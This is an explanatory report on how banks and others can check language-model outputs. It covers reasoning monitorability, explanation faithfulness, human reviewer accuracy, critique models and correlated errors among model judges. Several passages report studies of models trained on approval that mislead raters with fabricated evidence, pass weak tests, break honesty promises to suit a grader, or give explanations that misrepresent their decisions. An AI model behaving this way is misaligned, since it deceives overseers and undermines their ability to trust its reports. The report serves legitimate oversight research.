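In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which presents a suite of tests in which one model performs a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, some tests check whether the monitor can tell if a planted change influenced the answer. Others check whether it can tell which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model's output has some measurable property, such as containing code that cheats on a test. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor catches with the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that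 flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

On the same suite, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor from its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Astra can also do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. As models improve, fewer tasks will be hard enough to require written reasoning.

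Models may already be able to do much routine bank work without written reasoning. In Huyut's sanctions test, the models decided most alerts correctly with written reasoning switched off. A bank can check this for each task by running the model on the same cases with and without written reasoning. If accuracy hardly changes, the model does not need the text to reach most of its answers, and the text may be a rationalisation. The comparison requires a model whose reasoning can be switched off, and OpenAI has no current plans to let customers do this with Astra.

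### Checking an argument and predicting the next case

Suppose a model refuses a loan and writes that the firm's sales fell by 30 per cent, and that the bank's policy is to refuse firms whose sales have fallen by more than a quarter. If the accounts and the policy confirm this, the refusal is justified, even if the model refused because of the branch manager's note. The written reasoning therefore doesn't have to be faithful for a reviewer to check whether the refusal is justified.

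The cause of the refusal matters when the challenger asks about the next applicant. If the note caused it, another firm with the same fall in sales but no note may get its loan. The model would then be treating similar cases differently, even though its first decision was correct and well argued.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help with this kind of prediction. A model answers a question, such as whether a person with a certain job and education earns more than $50,000, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a question that differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement. If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with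 them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, a score of 30 per cent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations achieved between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible gain in prediction accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its behaviour that an outsider cannot supply. But even with the best explanations, about two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained.

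Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predicting models, which got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle is defensible, and a reader who checked only the argument would have found little wrong with it, even though it did not predict the model's next choice.

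In the income questions, changes to education made misleading explanations about 40 per cent more likely, while changes to sex or race did not make them more likely. A lender might have expected sex and race to produce the most misleading explanations, because a model has reason to avoid mentioning them. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to the task. This somewhat eases the concern about concealed prejudice, but it means the explanations are least dependable on the factors a lender cares about most.

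Approving a model and approving a single refusal therefore require different work. To approve a model, a validator should treat its explanations as predictions and test them by removing the note, changing the surname or reversing the order of two borrowers. Written reasoning that has not passed such tests is poor evidence of conceptual soundness. A computer can run thousands of these comparisons overnight. Before each refusal is approved, however, someone has to read the reasoning, check the figures and look for steps that do not follow.

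## People checking model reasoning without help

Many banks plan to have an employee read a language model's output before the bank acts on it. Experiments have measured how well readers, programmers and doctors check outputs without another model's help, although none of the experiments described below involved bank staff. People who had little time and no answer of their own often accepted wrong outputs, in some tests more than half the time. Experts who had already worked on the same question did better, but some of them rejected correct answers.

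### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. Raters can reward only what looks correct to them, so ratings can rise without the answers becoming more correct. For example, if raters prefer confident answers with quotations, training favours those answers even when the quotations are invented.

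Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods. In one task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

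| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Flawed outputs detected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages; human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 59.0%, 34.9% |
| Passages; ratings of general chatbot conversations | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Programs; the two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 70.4%, 52.1% |

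The outputs hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, the readers made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. The detection rates are probably too high, because Wen and colleagues counted anyone who was unsure about a wrong output as disagreeing with it.

The study's figures suggest that false alarms were common, although they are not among its four measures. Before training, the programmers misjudged 31.3 per cent of all programs but only 29.6 per cent of the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues left some wrong programs out of the second figure, but if the programmers did about as well on those, they must have rejected more than 31 per cent of the correct programs.

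The decline came from changes in the wrong outputs, not from a lack of effort. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgments. Readers used their full three minutes with both the untrained and the trained model, and the student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The untrained model's arguments might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, but the trained model's were consistent and supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence. The trained model's programs were also more tangled and harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while some from the trained model passed every test.

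The programming result is partly a product of the experiment's design. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available. A model trained that way will learn to pass simple tests. But the reward was a fairly realistic substitute for human checking, since it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other. The models were also very small by today's standards, and larger ones make fewer errors to begin with.

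When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often. Developers can do this for mathematics and code, where software can check the result, but not for judging whether a small firm deserves a loan. Automatic grading can also cause a problem, because a model may change its behaviour to suit what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained a late training version of OpenAI's o3 on documents describing a grader. The model broke a promise of honesty in 87 per cent of runs after training on documents that described a grader rewarding task completion, compared with 9 per cent after training on documents that described one rewarding honesty.

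### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

Readers can come to trust a model's explanation even if the model was not trained on approval. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 members of the public answers and explanations from three older models. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Judging by the pay, they spent about a minute on each multiple-choice question.

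Steyvers and colleagues scored the estimates by how often a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the participants scored about 59 to 60 per cent. The models' own probabilities, which software can read but users normally do not see, scored 75 to 78 per cent. These probabilities therefore provided better information about the models' errors than their explanations conveyed.

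Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Some participants saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", some saw a sentence or two of reasons, and some saw a paragraph of up to about 115 words. People trusted the answers more as the explanations grew longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with the long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare statements, which is too close to count as a difference.

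On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. By overruling the model, participants made the results slightly worse, which is unsurprising because most of them knew little about the subjects.

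Matching a model's wording to its own probability of being right did help people judge its answers. Readers are less confident in an answer when the model writes "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of always matching the two by keeping only the responses in which they happened to match. Participants' confidence in those responses followed the models' accuracy much more closely, but their own answers did not improve, because they had nothing better to replace a doubtful answer with. A bank reviewer who recognises that a draft is doubtful does not need to supply the right answer, and can send the draft to a colleague who knows the subject.

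### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors are the closest parallel to professional reviewers, because they are experts and answer for their decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. One group got unmodified recommendations, while the other got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

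The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those three as the other group did, they were right in only about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. The bad advice probably hurt accuracy even more among the doctors who read it, since only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

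Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, or undue trust in the machine. Their comparison does not fully establish this, because the other group had correct advice and some of the gap may reflect the help that the first group did not get. A group with no advice would have separated the two effects. The review article *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared their performance with and without advice. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone, which supports Qazi and colleagues' interpretation.

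Experience helps people catch wrong suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified 19.8 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. The radiologists may have detected slightly more errors than these figures show, because some may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category.

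Doctors also fail to use correct advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases, and gave half of the doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have rejected its good suggestions or not asked it the right questions. Medical Economics reports that in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, people distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

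More sceptical reviewers catch a larger share of flawed outputs but also raise more false alarms. A bank therefore cannot reduce both missed flaws and false alarms by telling its reviewers to be more or less sceptical. Reviewers need help telling sound outputs from flawed ones.

### Experts who already knew the question

In Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the reviewers knew the problems unusually well because they had written two unpublished papers on them. They gave AI agents the central question of each paper, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer it, then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

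The reviewers' criticisms were substantive. One agent had tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. A reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had studied personality traits that seemed hand-picked. A reader who had not tried to answer the same question might have thought these choices reasonable.

This success is weaker evidence than it seems that reviewers can detect flawed work. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Neither agent tried to hide its failures, and both submitted work that their own automated reviews had rated below the acceptance threshold. Because the study included two bad papers and no good ones, it also cannot show how often such reviewers would mistake a good paper for a bad one.

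Ordinary peer review is still a useful comparison. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Conference reviewers are often experts in the general field, but they have only a few hours to review a paper and have not spent months on its question.

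Even specialists who have worked out the answer can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a model could not look up or easily guess. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. The organisers took several apparent mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra back to the physicists who had set the problems, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right each time, which raised its score to 49 out of 50.

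The physicists' answers were good for finding disagreements with the model, but they could not show who was wrong. A bank that treated its reviewer's answers as correct would have recorded these false alarms as detected flaws. Agreement can also mislead, because if the expert and the model make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to look again. The problem extends beyond this test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found that the evaluations themselves were broken.

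A correct reference answer can also lead a judge to mark a valid proof wrong. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts with mathematical training examined 29 AI proofs that an automated judge had marked wrong. They confirmed errors in 26 and cleared the other three. The judge had compared those three with a human proof that covered an additional case and treated the omission as a gap, although the AI had proved exactly what the statement required.

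Experts with plenty of time also leave errors in their own work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorem statements from a leading journal, which specialists translated into a language that a computer can check and reviewed by hand. Later AI audits led them to mistakes in 11 of the translations. For seven more papers, the audits revealed missing assumptions, mostly trivial, without which the published theorem was false. Mistakes in 11 of 50 reviewed statements is a poor result for specialists, although it is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the manual review had already caught.

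### When reviewers find nothing wrong

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results that a model had produced, along with formal versions that a computer had checked. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of individual chapters and found no confirmed error in any of the main results. With formal proofs already available, the reviewers may have had no important errors to find, so we can infer little from their record about how many they would have caught if there had been any.

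In one false alarm, a reviewer reported that a lemma confused success with failure. The objection was sound for the formula the reviewer saw, but the original formula had a bar over one symbol to indicate failure, and software had dropped the bar when extracting the text from a PDF. A bank that feeds scanned accounts through similar software runs the same risk. A missing minus sign could make a reviewer reject a sound recommendation or accept a bad one, so reviewers should check serious objections against the original document.

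Sienicki and Sienicki also separate four findings that people easily run together:

- *Confirmed error*: the reviewer has shown that a statement is false or an inference invalid.
- *Unresolved gap*: a necessary step lacks adequate justification.
- *Expository omission*: a missing derivation can be filled in without changing the claim.
- *Verification incomplete*: the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge.

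They put one chapter in the last category because a reviewer found several analytic steps too compressed to check. A bank employee who can only approve or reject a draft has no way to report that some steps couldn't be checked. An employee who spends three minutes on a long loan file can often honestly say only that they found nothing wrong, but the system records this as an approval.

### Why some reviewers find the flaws

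The most important difference between these cases appears to be whether reviewers had another way to reach the answer. The researchers in Kirgis's study and the physicists in Chandra's had themselves worked on the questions. The participants in Steyvers's experiment had only the model's explanation, and they did little better than chance. Reviewers can sometimes check a claim without a full solution. If a model writes that a firm's sales fell by 30 per cent, someone with the accounts can check it in a minute. Checking whether the model overlooked a more important fact takes far longer, because the reviewer must read the whole file.

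Time matters partly because reviewers need it to use the evidence they have. Wen's readers had the passage, but only three minutes to work with it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The answer key came from other people, who had no time limit, so human readers could find the right answers. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their experiment cannot show how much five or ten more minutes would improve detection.

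Reviewers with enough time may still skip the laborious parts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. One said a human reviewer would not open the raw code to find a particular fault. Another, who had not gone through all the code, thought an AI reviewer's objection was right, and a third used Anthropic's Claude Code to check an objection. When a bank asks for human review, the reviewer may likewise sign off on another model's opinion.

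Expertise helps most when it is in the subject of the question. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misclassified more than half of the images that came with wrong advice. A general course on AI did not protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from wrong advice. A loan officer who knows the borrower's industry would probably challenge a model's reasoning better than someone who has learned how language models work, although no study here has compared the two.

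Flaws are also far more common in experiments than a bank would tolerate. Half the recommendations for one group in Qazi's trial contained planted errors, as did 12 of the last 40 in the mammogram study. People miss rare targets more often, as Breeden warned. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading prose is a different task, but a similar effect would mean that laboratory detection rates overstate the share of flaws people would catch in practice.

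False alarms also matter more when flaws are rare. Before training, Wen's programmers seem to have detected roughly 70 per cent of flaws and rejected roughly 30 per cent of sound outputs. If only 20 of 1,000 outputs were flawed, a reviewer with those rates would make 14 justified rejections and 294 mistaken ones. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) discusses a system that writes 100 mathematical papers a day, one of them wrong. Checking a paper may be no easier than writing it, and readers have not learned when to trust the system, as they have with human authors. The essay concludes that any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable. That goes too far, because mathematicians have always worked with a literature that contains mistakes, and software can now check many proofs. But few of a bank's documents contain anything like a formal proof that software could check.

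### Green's objection to human oversight rules

If people detect so few errors, a rule that requires human review may do harm by making a weak system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policy documents. Some policies restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some stress that officials can override the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more, even when the explanation has nothing to do with how the algorithm works.

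The second part of the argument is about responsibility. An agency adopts an algorithm that it would not trust to act alone, and reassures critics that a person makes the final decision. That person cannot reliably catch the algorithm's errors, but the agency and the supplier blame them when an error causes harm. Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

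Green finds a similar evasion in a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when they had discretion over the sentence. It upheld the sentence in this case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if scores do change some sentences, the judge's discretion alone does not show that the changes are improvements.

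These rules, like the OCC's description of a human in the loop, give the reviewer influence and assume competence, so Green's objection is a serious one for banks. A manager who knows someone approves every draft may see less need to validate the model, and in the bank's records the approvals will look like evidence of control.

Green's evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Much of the evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, which is plausible when nobody can yet know the outcome but less so for a contract summary, which a reviewer can check against the contract. Reviewers of language model outputs are likely to do better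 with claims they can check against a source than with forecasts and overall judgments.

One well-known way to improve review is to have people reach a preliminary decision before they see the machine's advice, so that they can compare the two. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a bank that introduces them should expect complaints from its staff.

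Green accepts that such methods are promising and calls their potential an open empirical question, but doubts they can remove the problem. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff in some respect, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Requiring reviewers to decide every case before seeing the model's draft also saves the bank almost no labour, because they still do the original job in full.

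As a compromise, the bank could use the method only for the most consequential decisions and a random sample of the rest. It would learn from the sampled cases how often the reviewer and the model disagree. Given the experience of Chandra's physicists, it should send each disagreement to a third person without revealing which answer came from the model. Planted errors measure how often reviewers catch mistakes and can also give them practice. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a platform for programming students that inserts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code and gives feedback as the students repair them.

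Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that people can oversee it, ideally testing laypeople first and then the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's justification and evidence. Even excellent oversight would not justify a use that is itself wrong, as Green believes police use of facial recognition is. Someone who approves individual outputs cannot raise that objection effectively, so whoever challenges the model as a whole must raise it.

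Banks could adopt the experimental part without waiting for a rule. Before relying on loan officers to check a model's recommendations, a bank can test the officers on files with planted flaws, giving them only as much time per file as they will have in practice. If they catch only a third of the flaws, as Wen's readers did after training, the bank should not count their approval as a safeguard.

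## Critique models as challengers

A critique model is a language model that looks for flaws in another model's output, or in its own, and describes them in words. It can read a long loan file in seconds, and its reviews do not become less thorough after the first hundred files. Most of the evidence comes from computer code, where critics find many errors that people miss but also report errors that do not exist. A harder problem is that a critic built much like the model it checks may overlook the same errors.

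### Where the flawed examples come from

To train a critic, a developer needs flawed answers and good descriptions of what is wrong with them. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI paid people to write the descriptions. These labellers asked questions about stories and articles, a model answered each with a short summary, and the labellers criticised the summaries. One summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. The researchers trained the model to write similar critiques, and also to estimate whether an answer had a flaw and whether a critique was helpful.

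Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Labellers found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with the model's help. The writers judged 73 per cent of the unaided critiques valid and 71 per cent of the aided ones, so the improvement did not come from indiscriminate criticism. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. They were also told to read only as much of each passage as they needed, so some of the gain may simply reflect that the model had read all of it.

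The model could recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A bank could use these unexplained warnings to decide which drafts a person should read first, but the reader would still have to find the flaw.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to review code. Most of its training examples contained planted bugs. Contractors took programs that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each bug as if a reviewer had caught it. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

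The contractor then compared three model-written critiques of the altered program with the description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor recorded whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed another serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug, and then rated its overall quality.

McAleese and colleagues then trained the critic on the overall ratings using RLHF, the method that made the models in Wen's experiment more misleading. Planted bugs reduce the risk of misleading critiques because the rater knows at least one thing a good critique must contain. Raters agreed more often when they had a known bug to look for, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

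### People, critics and teams

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software library involved, and some bugs were hard to see. McAleese and colleagues accept that better human reviewers exist.

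A second comparison used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a person had already caught once. These were easier and less severe than the planted ones. Raters who did not know where each critique came from compared three kinds of reviewer:

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks | Preferred to a contractor's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
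| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

In the teams, the contractor started with the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often kept or deleted comments but less often added any, which explains why the teams made fewer false complaints than the critic alone but did not find more problems. A bank that gives its reviewers a critic's report should therefore not rely on the reviewers to find problems the critic missed.

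CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person checked the answer with access to the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent received a similarly poor rating. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have influenced the people checking those answers.

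Critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to harder problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a competition problem, and they could not run code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce the programs, while an early version of the critic got one attempt at each critique. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the result, but they did not test whether a critic given more computation would have done better.

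### How many doubts a critic should report

A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to include the real flaw, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this tradeoff adjustable. They generated 28 critiques of each program, scored each with the model that had learned to predict ratings during RLHF, and added a bonus for every passage the critique objected to. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which found more real bugs but also invented more false ones, and the researchers did not know which bonus size was best.

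*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's later code reviewer, argues that a comment is worth making if the expected saving from a correct one exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment on a loan recommendation saves a bank $200, checking any comment costs $20, and a false alarm costs another $30 in lost trust. A comment with probability *p* of being right is then worth 200*p* − 20 − 30(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive when *p* is above about 22 per cent. If a correct comment saves $2,000, the threshold falls to about 2.5 per cent. A critic tuned for routine e-mails would therefore leave out many doubts worth raising about a large loan.

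Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Giving the reviewer more context worked better than moving the threshold for flagging bugs. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code, instead of seeing only the changed lines. For a bank, the equivalent would be giving the critic the accounts, the correspondence and the lending policy along with the draft.

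### Automated code review in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was checking every proposed code change inside the company and more than 100,000 a day outside it. Authors changed their code after 52.7 per cent of its comments on OpenAI's own code. The figure was 46 per cent for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computation, the share of known bugs it found fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share a blind spot, although the two kinds of code could differ in other ways.

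Anthropic released a similar tool in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a team of agents that reviews nearly every proposed change at the company, where code output per engineer had tripled in a year. The Decoder reports that the share of changes receiving substantive review comments has risen from 16 to 54 per cent. A review costs $15 to $25 on average. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. That figure may understate the false alarms, because engineers can ignore a comment without marking it, and it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed.

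Tests with known bugs can measure how many a model misses, but the result depends heavily on which bugs are chosen. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 100 programs with planted bugs and 50 real changes in which developers had fixed a bug. It scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes. A reviewer that found 10 per cent of the bugs, with 5 per cent of its reports correct, would score about 0.066.

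The figure for real bugs may understate the models' performance, since a list of known bugs can omit genuine problems that a reviewer finds, and stronger models than these five were already available. Even so, the gap is too large for a bank to treat a critic's score on planted flaws as its detection rate in practice. A higher price did not guarantee better results, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better overall than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at less than a third of the cost. All five models missed nearly every bug that made a program slow without making it wrong.

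### When the critic shares the model's blind spots

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a model produces 100 flawed answers. An independent critic that misses 30 per cent of flaws leaves 30 undetected. A critic that shares the model's blind spot on 60 of the answers misses all 60, plus 30 per cent of the other 40, leaving 72 undetected.

A second, equally good and independent critic would reduce the 30 missed flaws to 9. A second critic with the same blind spot would reduce the 72 missed flaws only to about 64, because neither critic can detect the 60 in the blind spot. Testing a critic with planted flaws can also hide the problem. If all the planted flaws lie outside the blind spot, the bank will measure a detection rate of 70 per cent, while the critic catches only 28 per cent of the flaws the model actually makes.

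Researchers call such shared mistakes correlated errors, meaning that two models err on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models and questions with three wrong options each, the models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their companies differed.

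Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers when they had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A weak critic may therefore flag many of a strong model's correct answers as wrong.

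Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity differently. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 80 per cent on four-option questions. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer 64 per cent of the time and on the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3 per cent. If their observed agreement is 80 per cent, they exceed expected agreement by 14.7 points out of a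 possible 34.7, which gives a CAPA of 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, judged 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes this trend.

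The pattern persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two models are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, one is wrong in about 60 per cent of the cases where the other is wrong.

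Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average correlation. For these three judges, the formula gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, so a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than it looks. Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

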